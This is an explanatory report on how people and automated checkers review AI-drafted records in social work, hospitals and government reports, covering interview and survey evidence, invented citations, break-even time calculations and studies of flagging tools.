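The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, studied these tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation concerned with legal rights in social care, summarises the institute's report, *Scribe and Prejudice*. The researchers carried out 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, mostly with social workers who had used the tools and the rest with managers and outside experts.

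The social workers agreed that they were responsible for checking the drafts, but disagreed widely about what that involved. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that some went through each document line by line and took so long that the tool saved them no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the council's system. CASCAIDr reports that the longer checks took about an hour, while Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that some people spent hours. Parker, an associate director at the institute, thinks it is unclear how much checking these drafts need.

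*Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, describes a draft that recorded suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned. The social worker noticed and removed them before filing, and told researchers that without the check, the error "could have had implications further on down the road". Another social worker described errors that had reached children's records, such as wrong names or someone talking about their cat, because a colleague hadn't proofread the text properly.

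Nobody in the interviews reported leaving an AI error in their own records. Bruff said that people felt confident they caught the errors in their own work but worried about those they saw in colleagues' work. At least some of that confidence must be misplaced, unless the researchers interviewed only careful staff. The doctors in Biro's study were similarly confident in the drafts, even though they had missed most of the errors.

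Training was also uneven, and some social workers thought they hadn't had enough to benefit from the tool. The institute wants training to cover the specific risks of AI records, such as invented text, bias and consent, instead of general digital skills. Even a well-trained reviewer could struggle with some of these. Parker gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries, which might be harder to spot than a false statement. Each record could look reasonable on its own, and the bias would show only when someone compared many of them.

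Interviews can show how differently people work, but not how often errors get through. The sample was also small, and the researchers relied on people's own accounts of their checking. Bruff said it was hard to know how frequent the errors were, partly because councils mostly evaluate the tools by how much time they save. One social worker said team discussions were more often about "How much time has it saved you?" than about quality.

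The same pressure affects what happens to the saved time. One manager wanted to test whether AI could let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. Morgan said some other areas had used the time to give staff more cases, which Dumfries and Galloway had decided not to do. According to Parker, most of the social workers interviewed could still choose how to spend the saved time, but one team leader thought targets could change that. Parker argues that employers should protect some of the saved time for reviewing drafts.

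The time needed for checking will matter more as the expected savings grow. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports a National Audit Office case study of a transcription tool that could save probation officers in England and Wales an estimated 450,000 staff hours a year. Before cutting posts or raising caseloads to match such an estimate, a service would need to subtract the time that careful checking takes.

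The records can also affect court decisions. In September 2026, Hilborne reported a warning of "significant risks" for family justice from social workers' use of the tools (*Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, 2026). Two months later, the UK government published guidance on AI in social care, announced in the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The institute's interviews predate this guidance, so they describe a period when councils were largely making their own rules.

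### What hospital staff say they check

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of self-reported checking at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Between January and March 2026, 315 doctors, nurses and public health specialists were invited to take part, and 126 responses were analysed. Fifty-six respondents used AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly for referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries. Nine in ten of them used ChatGPT, and only about one in five knew of any guidance from the hospital.

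On average, regular users estimated that they checked 70% of AI outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Of these 56 users, 36 (64%) had found an error that could have affected a patient's care.

If errors are equally common in the documents that staff check line by line and the ones they don't, perfect checking of the first group would catch only 70% of all errors. Staff who caught half the errors in the first group would catch 35% overall, plus any they noticed while skimming the rest. The survey didn't ask how staff chose which documents to check line by line. They may have chosen the riskiest ones, which would make the overall rate higher.

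"Line by line" doesn't necessarily mean against the source, either, so even a careful reader could miss omissions.

People who trusted the tools more tended to check less (the correlation was −0.31, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). People who had found a serious error checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for those who hadn't. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show whether finding an error makes people more careful or careful people find more errors. Some people who never found an error may also have had good drafts.

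The survey covers one hospital, and fewer than half of the people invited replied. All the figures for checking are the staff's own estimates, and people may exaggerate how often they do what they know they should. The same caution applies to the survey in *2026 Future Ready Healthcare* (2026) by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells information products to clinicians. In that survey, 77% of clinicians reported validating AI-generated health outputs, close to the 78% of patients who expect their doctors to do so. Neither figure measures how thorough the validation is.

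### What clinicians change in a scribe's notes

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed edits directly by comparing AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes from a California health system. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used two commercial AI scribes between September 2024 and August 2025. Software marked every changed word, and eight researchers classified the changes in 713 short passages.

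Most of the changes affected clinical content. A passage could have several kinds of change, so the figures below add up to more than 100%.

| What the clinician changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medicines | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Certainty of a statement | 4.1% |
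| Politeness or rapport | 3.1% |

One edit replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with 500 mg, and another changed a past hospital admission to an emergency department visit. Clinicians also toned down statements that were too definite, for example by changing "due to" to "likely due to". In one note, a clinician changed the draft's diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, to a suspected drug reaction, in line with a negative blood test.

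These edits are good evidence that clinicians read at least some of the drafts before approving them. Clinicians changed doses and diagnoses, which takes knowledge of the patient and some attention.

But the study can't show how many errors the clinicians caught. Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the results leave out every draft filed unchanged, whether it needed no changes or nobody had read it. The researchers had no recordings of the consultations and didn't check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct.

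An edit also doesn't show what the clinician compared the draft with. Someone who adds a dose may have looked it up in the patient's record or remembered it. To observe checking directly, a hospital would have to log whether the reviewer opened the transcript, the medication list or the relevant test result before sign-off, though even that wouldn't prove the reviewer had read it.

Some errors surface only when patients read their own records. In August 2026 Healthwatch England, which represents patients, warned that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribe products were in use and none was regulated as a medical device. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that patients often spotted the errors themselves. If a patient finds an error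 in a signed note, the clinician's check missed it. Patients can recognise a medicine they have never taken, but may not know that a test result is missing.

### How much editing a draft needs

Doctors can have little time to reply to patients. Tim Burdick, a family doctor at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, sees around 15 patients a day and answers messages after work. The messages can add up to roughly 500 a week, according to NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026).

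Burdick and colleagues tested whether AI drafts would reduce this work. They analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). (A summary by JUCM, an urgent care journal, gives 144,000.) The researchers had several language models draft replies and built a tool to compare the drafts with replies written by clinicians. The more a draft differed in substance from the clinician's reply, the more editing they expected it to need.

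The best models reduced the expected editing by 25% to 26%. Patient Care Online (2026) attributes the 26% reduction to TADPOLE, a system the researchers developed. They concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

AI mistakes may cost doctors time, but the research team didn't time any doctors. It plans to study how long the editing takes, according to *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (Kelly, 2026). Comparing a draft with another doctor's reply could overstate the work, since a draft can differ from what a doctor would have written and still be fine to send. It could also understate the work, because it leaves out the time a doctor spends checking the draft against the patient's record.

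Evidence from New York suggests that AI drafts save a small amount of time. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. Clinicians who had AI drafts available used them about 20% of the time. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the drafts cut response times by 7%, or about 20 seconds per message, but notes that the effort of reviewing them might offset the gain.

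Burdick would save about two and three-quarter hours a week if each of his 500 weekly messages took 20 seconds less. But 20 seconds is barely enough to open one source, and comparing a single figure with the right passage takes perhaps 45 seconds, so one extra check per message would more than use up the saving. The New York study used models that are now old, and newer ones may save more time, though the Dartmouth results suggest that even recent drafts need a lot of work.

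AI drafts can help clinicians even when they save no time. Stanford Medicine (2024) reported that clinicians in an earlier Stanford pilot found that answering messages took less mental effort and left them less exhausted, although measurements showed no time saved. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch. But an employer who mistakes the clinicians' relief for spare time and gives them more messages could easily lose that benefit.

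### A worked example of the break-even point

The following example is invented. A benefits office sends letters that explain decisions to claimants. A caseworker takes 12 minutes to write one without AI. With AI, it takes one minute to produce and open the draft, and three minutes to fix the wording. The draft therefore saves time only if

checking time < 12 − 1 − 3 = 8 minutes.

If checking takes eight minutes, the tool saves no time. At a rough guess, the full source-validation checklist takes ten and a half minutes, which would make each letter two and a half minutes slower than writing it by hand. This may slightly overstate the delay, because someone writing by hand should also look up the current rule, and the 12 minutes for writing by hand may not include that.

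Some drafts will be too poor to use. Suppose the caseworker rejects one in five after reading it for two minutes, then writes the letter from scratch. Each of those letters takes 15 minutes, including the time spent reading the draft. To average 12 minutes a letter, the caseworker can spend at most seven and a quarter minutes checking each of the other four drafts.

The office's targets matter even more. Suppose the caseworker has four hours a day for letters, and every draft is usable:

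| Letters expected in four hours | Minutes per letter | Minutes left for checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the same as without AI) | 12 | 8 |
| 24 | 10 | 6 |
| 30 | 8 | 4 |
| 40 | 6 | 2 |
| 60 | 4 | 0 |

If a manager doubles the target to 40 letters, the caseworker has two minutes to check each one, whatever the sign-off policy requires. That is about as long as the quickest social workers spent. It leaves no time to open the current rates page, so the caseworker will skip it without being told to.

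The break-even point also leaves out the time staff later spend dealing with errors. Suppose one letter in ten is wrong and five minutes of checking catches half of the errors. Checking then prevents one wrong letter in 20, so the office spends 100 minutes for each error it stops. This takes more staff time than it saves if a wrong letter leads to a 30-minute phone call, but it saves time overall if the letter leads to an appeal that takes a whole day. Checking may be worthwhile in either case for the claimant, who could lose a month's income.

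If the office checks the riskiest letters most carefully, it might allow eight minutes for letters that refuse or stop a payment, which cancels the saving on those letters, and two minutes for letters that confirm an appointment. If half the letters were of each kind, the average check would take five minutes and the office would still save three minutes a letter. Whatever times it chooses, it should subtract the checking time before it sets a target or reports a saving.

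### Invented citations in official documents

Lack of time doesn't fully explain some of the best-known checking failures. Several government reports have been published with references to work that doesn't exist, even though such reports take months and many people work on them.

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a review of the computer system it uses to penalise welfare claimants who break the rules. The consulting firm Deloitte had written it for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited a non-existent book by a law professor at his university. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. That October, the department told the Associated Press that Deloitte had confirmed some footnotes and references were wrong. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its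 fee and disclosed in the corrected report that it had used a generative AI system. It didn't answer the Associated Press's question about whether AI had produced the errors.

In May 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a health workforce plan written by Deloitte. The plan ran to more than 500 pages and cost almost C$1.6 million. The Independent, a local news outlet, found at least four citations to research that doesn't appear to exist. Deloitte Canada told Fortune that AI had not written the report but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". The firm stood by its recommendations and promised to correct the references.

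In a third case, the use of AI is only suspected, though on good evidence. The news outlet NOTUS found that the US government's *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health, also from May 2025, cited several studies that don't exist. An epidemiologist credited with one of them confirmed that she hadn't written it. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government replaced the report with a corrected version. The Washington Post found that some of the report's links contained a marker associated with OpenAI's tools.

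These were the easiest errors in this subject to catch, because a reviewer can search for a title without knowing anything about welfare law or nursing. At 15 seconds each, checking 150 references would take less than 40 minutes, plus some time to follow up the ones that didn't appear. That is very little time for a report that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most likely, nobody had the job of checking. The client may have assumed that the consultants had done it, and a senior consultant may have assumed that a junior one had.

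If nobody looked up the titles, probably nobody checked whether the real sources supported the claims either, since that takes much longer. A reader who finds four made-up references has good reason to recheck the others before relying on them, even if Deloitte is right that its recommendations didn't depend on the false ones.

Defenders of human review can fairly reply that published failures are a selected sample. Journalists write about a report that cites invented studies, but not about one whose writer deleted an invented study before anyone else saw it. The social worker who removed a false reference to suicidal thoughts made a correction that would normally go unreported, and Guo's edited notes may contain many more. We can't calculate a failure rate from three embarrassing reports without knowing how many others people wrote with AI and checked properly.

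Public scandals could also make review seem to fail on citations more often than it does, while leaving out most of its failures on individual cases. Anyone with internet access can look up the references in a public report, so outsiders are unusually likely to find an invented one. But an out-of-date income limit in a letter to one claimant may never reach anyone who knows the right figure.

Offices could better estimate how many serious errors reviewers catch by having them record the ones they stop, then adding those that patients, claimants or auditors find later. If reviewers in one office stopped 90 serious errors and others later found ten, the catch rate would be at most 90%, because some errors may remain undiscovered. Recording a correction might take a minute, which would also have to be subtracted from the time that AI drafting saves.

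## Can automated help close the gap?

Reviewers who check drafts carefully spend much of their time searching. To verify one dose, a reviewer might spend 40 seconds finding the right line in the record and five comparing it with the draft. People who favour automated help want software to do the searching. It can compare every sentence of a draft with every page of a record, which would tire a reviewer, and then show the reviewer the relevant passage or the suspect sentence. Someone who knows the patient or claimant still makes the decision.

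This argument is strongest if reviewers miss errors because they are tired or short of time rather than because they lack judgement. A doctor who overlooks a wrong dose in a long note would probably notice it if it appeared beside the correct one. An office could then file fewer errors without changing its sign-off rule or staff. But the software can also be wrong, and reviewers are as prone to automation bias with its warnings as with the draft. Experiments suggest the benefit depends heavily on what the software shows.

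### Showing a passage or giving an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, compared three ways of helping people check AI answers. They recruited 162 members of the US public online and gave them three articles about threatened animals, with five AI answers about each. The researchers had a language model write plausible false versions of some answers, so that on average 30% were wrong. One false answer, for example, gave Alberta, Canada, as the location of a study done in Scotland.

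The researchers randomly assigned each person one kind of help. One group could search the whole article. Another got the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer. The third got a language model's explanation of the answer and couldn't see the article.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
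| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted, right or wrong | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the two above them. For every 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, the explanation group accepted 86.5 and made 19.2 mistakes. It accepted 16.5 more answers than the 70 that were right, so the wrong answers it accepted must outnumber the right answers it rejected by 16.5. Since these two kinds of mistake total 19.2, the group accepted about 17.9 wrong answers, or 60% of the 30. The result is approximate because the 30% error rate was an average.

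The overall accuracy of the three groups didn't differ significantly. People with explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the whole article, but made up for it by rejecting hardly any right ones. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy might choose the explanations for their speed without seeing that more wrong answers were accepted.

The problem would be even harder to see with better drafts. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and each group had behaved as it did before, the explanation group would have had the highest accuracy, at about 92%, compared with 89% for the group with the whole article and 84% for the group with passages. But the explanation group would still have accepted 60% of the wrong answers. An office comparing tools should therefore measure the catch rate and false alarms separately.

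Irons and colleagues explain the difference with older research on automation. Software that gathers information usually helps people, but software that also recommends a decision can make them pay less attention and miss its mistakes. Readers who are shown a passage have to compare it with the answer themselves. Three paragraphs about Scotland would make most people doubt an answer about Alberta. With an explanation, the comparison appears to have been done for them. People who saw explanations also trusted the AI that wrote the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the whole-article group.

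The experiment was a harsh test of explanations because the researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the false ones. They told participants, however, that a different AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. The model sometimes produced an argument against a false answer anyway. A checker that was allowed to reject answers would probably have done less harm.

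Passages have drawbacks too. People who saw them rejected about one right answer in six, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough evidence. For short facts such as a location, the kind of help made no detectable difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people did best with the whole article, although its advantage over passages could have been due to chance. A real tool should let the reviewer click from the passage to the full document, which this experiment didn't allow. Even then, neither the passage nor the full document would show that the information is out of date.

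### When evidence helps and a verdict hurts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found a similar pattern with a different task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

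The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while a person working alone was right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, against 71.3% for the majority vote of several people. The researchers therefore used the software for the sentences where its confidence was high and gave people the rest.

They then tested nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences, with about 72 people in each group. The only kind that significantly improved overall accuracy showed search results and selected quotations, with no reasoning or verdict. It raised the share of correct judgements from 69.3% to 73.3%.

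The benefit came from sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, where the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it had misjudged, people with the quotations scored 64.0% and people without help scored 61.5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Adding the software's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, more than the quotations alone did. But when the verdict was wrong, people did significantly worse than with no help. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing a confidence score next to the verdict didn't solve the problem, even though the scores were fairly accurate.

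The help also became less useful as people gained practice. In a later round, people from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and a display with the reasoning, verdict and confidence score made people less accurate. An experienced caseworker may gain little from a tool that helps a new one, so an office should test the tool with both.

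Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found the same contrast between sources and explanations in a wider review. They also found that general warnings that AI can make mistakes, the cheapest safeguard an office can add, had weak and mixed effects.

### How software can decide what to flag

Another approach is for software to highlight the sentences most likely to be wrong. It is hard to choose how suspicious a sentence must be before the software flags it. If the threshold is too high, errors get through, and if it is too low, the reviewer has to reread nearly everything.

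In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a language model to judge five times whether the source supports each sentence in a summary. "Supported" counts as 1, "partial" as 0.5 and "unsupported" as 0, and the average is the sentence's score. The system flags every sentence that scores at or below a threshold, which they set by testing it on summaries with known errors.

Suppose a hospital has 99 summaries and knows which sentences in them are unsupported. It wants no more than 15% of future summaries, on average, to contain an unsupported sentence that has not been flagged. The figures below are invented.

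| Flag sentences scoring at or below | Flags per summary | Summaries with an unflagged error | (That number + 1) ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 28 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 19 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 12 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5 | 0.06 |

The extra 1 adds a safety margin by counting the next, unseen summary as a failure. Both 0.7 and 0.9 meet the 15% target, and the hospital picks 0.7 because it produces fewer flags.

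The guarantee applies on average over many summaries, so it doesn't mean that any particular summary is safe. It also holds only if the hospital has labelled the 99 summaries correctly and future summaries resemble them. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5 supplied the labels.

With a 15% target, the system flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences across five collections of documents, including 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. In a set of 46 documents, it flagged 88% of the sentences that two clinicians had identified as unsupported.

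For omissions, the system highlights source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary. This worked reasonably well for short documents. For doctor–patient conversations, it highlighted 29% of the source. For one collection of hospital discharge summaries, it had to highlight about 236 of the 359 source sentences to meet its target. At three seconds a sentence, reading them would still take 12 minutes, compared with 18 for the whole source.

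### Three clinicians with and without flags

Bedi and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the system with three clinicians, who each reviewed 25 AI summaries, some with flags and some without. The clinicians marked important source sentences that each summary had left out, then edited the summary.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinician marked | 50.4% | 60.3% |
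| Omissions that the clinician marked or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Unsupported sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% counts every omission the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The fairer comparison is with the 60.3% that clinicians marked themselves, and that increase was not statistically significant. The flags don't explain the extra corrections to unsupported sentences, because clinicians edited flagged and unflagged ones at similar rates.

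The flags may not have improved the final summaries. When GPT-5 assessed 70 of the edited versions, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without flags. No clinician scored the final versions.

The study was also very small, with only three clinicians, all of them co-authors of the paper. Without flags, two of them found 70% and 63% of the omissions, while the third found 20%. One clinician rewrote most of the summaries from scratch and so had less use for the flags. The study shows that it is practical to show reviewers flags without slowing them down, but it can't establish how much flags would help in a hospital.

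Clinicians also saw many false alarms. Each review had about 25 omission flags, and only 17.7% of the flagged sentences were omissions according to the GPT-5 labels. But those labels may have been too narrow, since the clinicians' own marks matched them only 15.2% of the time.

### Finding what a note leaves out

An LLM judge is a second language model that checks a draft for errors. Fox and colleagues tested whether these judges can detect omissions in clinic notes. They listed the facts in each consultation transcript, corrected a note until it contained all of them, and then made a copy with a single error. The flawed copy lacked a fact in 298 of the 500 resulting pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202.

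The first test was whether a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the correct version. A result of 1 means it always did, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Eight versions of the judge got 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

Omissions are hard for automated judges to catch because, unlike an invented diagnosis, they leave no sentence to compare with the transcript. Clinics also don't have a correct version of the same note for comparison. On single notes, the best of the eight judges flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, which makes it almost useless for finding omissions. Some judges that also had to check for completeness flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about a third of the complete ones.

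Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Fox and colleagues tried two ways of doing this:

- **Separate steps.** A model lists the facts without seeing the note, and another step grades their importance. The software then checks whether each fact is present, and flags the note if a critical one is absent. This caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes.
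- **One long prompt.** A model lists and checks the facts in a single call, with extra computing time for reasoning. This caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

Detection rates were higher for omissions graded critical, at 39.7% and 58.9%. The separate steps cost about $0.45 a note and identify the missing fact. The single prompt costs about a tenth as much but returns only a score, so the reviewer still has to find what is missing.

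Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. At the overall rates, the separate steps would flag about 25 of those notes and 24 complete ones. The single prompt would flag 37 of the incomplete notes and 56 complete ones. Either would be a useful extra check, but both would leave most omissions for the reviewer to find.

On real notes from commercial scribes, the false-alarm rates rose to 22.4% and 44.2%. Some of those alarms may have been justified, because the strict panel that cleared the notes had dismissed many arguable errors. Still, a clinic would need to test the published thresholds on its own notes before adopting them. Of the 57 notes in which the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, the two methods caught none and four, respectively.

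The researchers' commercial interest, mentioned earlier, also applies here, and they designed the method with separate steps themselves. The doctor who compared the method's verdicts with those of an ordinary judge was also an author. However, they published the 500 pairs and the prompts, so others can repeat the main test.

One of their experiments suggests the hypothesis that human checklists may catch more omissions if the checker must record an answer for every item. Giving an ordinary automated judge the list of facts, but still asking for one overall score, raised its result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Requiring it to mark each fact "present" or "absent" raised the result to 0.79.

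Reviewers might benefit in the same way from marking where the draft gives the allergy, the changed dose and the follow-up date, instead of ticking "nothing important is missing" with the list beside them. But people may not share the model's weakness. The doctors replying to patient messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, and a tailored checklist added little for the programmers looking for security flaws. A trial could compare the two forms.

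### What happens where nothing is flagged

Flags may also make reviewers less careful with the rest of the draft. Suppose reviewers catch a third of errors without help. Software flags a quarter of the errors, and reviewers correct all of those. If they still catch a third of the remaining errors, the total rises to 50%. If they read only the flagged passages, it falls to 25%, which is worse than having no software. In this example, the software helps as long as reviewers catch more than one in nine (about 11%) of the errors it doesn't flag.

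With better software, reviewers can be more complacent and still benefit. If it flagged 60% of the errors, they would catch more with it than without it, even if they checked only the flagged passages. That is a strong reason to improve the flags, but the office has to know what share of the errors they cover.

The evidence is mixed on whether people stop looking for problems the software misses. The NHS breast-screening readers described earlier detected far fewer cancers when the AI had failed to mark them. The three clinicians in the summary study did much better. The software flagged 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians found a further 22.3% themselves, which is about half of those it missed and almost the same as their rate without help. But these clinicians were researchers testing their own system, and a clinician checking 200 summaries a month may behave differently.

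Sending people only the uncertain cases increases this risk, because nobody looks at the rest. In the DeepMind experiments, this arrangement was 91.3% accurate when people had the quotations, against 87.7% for the software alone, and people checked only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. But about 167 judgements were still wrong, and by calculation roughly 125 of those were on sentences that no person had checked. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so it may work less well on new ones.

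Screen design could reduce the danger. An unflagged sentence shouldn't get a green tick or the word "verified", since the software has only failed to find a problem. An office could also ask reviewers to check a few unflagged claims at random, and put some of its planted errors where the software is known to miss them.

### When the drafting and checking models share a blind spot

Automated flags help least when the checking model makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft. Both might misunderstand the same abbreviation, for example, or consider the same symptom unimportant. The reviewer then sees a fluent sentence with no flag, and may take that as independent confirmation that the sentence is correct.

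Bedi and colleagues found signs of this problem in two models from the same family, one that supplied their labels and one that checked the summaries. In consultation notes, clinicians identified 19 unsupported sentences that GPT-5 had labelled as supported. GPT-5-mini, the checking model, gave seven of them its top score. In a simulated worst case, where the labels missed errors that the checker also missed, 27% of summaries in one collection had an unflagged error, although the target was 15%. Setting the threshold more carefully can't fix this, because the labels don't mark these errors.

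*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in Berlin in which six AI models wrote entries in invented radiology records. Many cases included a realistic but misleading document, such as an old report that seemed current. With only basic access controls, 19.4% of attempts put a serious error in the record. The rate was 16.7% with fixed rules, including checks that cited sources existed and were current, but this drop could have been due to chance. Adding a language model as a checker lowered the rate to 13.2%.

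The safeguards prevented about a third of the serious errors, but between 64% and 68% of the actions they blocked would have caused no error. In the cases with a misleading document, the models opened it in 83% of attempts. It was cited in 58% of the wrong statements, so a reviewer who opened that citation would have found support for the mistake.

One of the six models was checked by a copy of itself. The researchers detected no difference between the models, but 48 basic cases may be too few to reveal one. The experiment therefore doesn't settle how much an office would gain by using a different model as the checker.

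Relying too heavily on an automated checker would do more harm if the checker shared the drafting model's blind spots, because it would leave more errors for reviewers to miss. Suppose a checker flags 60% of planted errors in a trial but only 20% of the errors its own model family makes in real drafts. If reviewers correct every flagged error and catch a third of the others, the overall catch rate is about 47%. If they come to trust the flags and catch only a tenth of the others, the rate is 28%, below the 33% they managed without the checker. An office could detect this problem only by testing the checker on naturally occurring errors that people had found independently.

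Using a checking model from another company should reduce shared mistakes, but it won't help if both models use the same outdated guide. The checker also needs sources that the draft didn't use. For the discharge summary, software that opened the heart clinic's letter could flag the conflict over bisoprolol even if the same model had written the draft.
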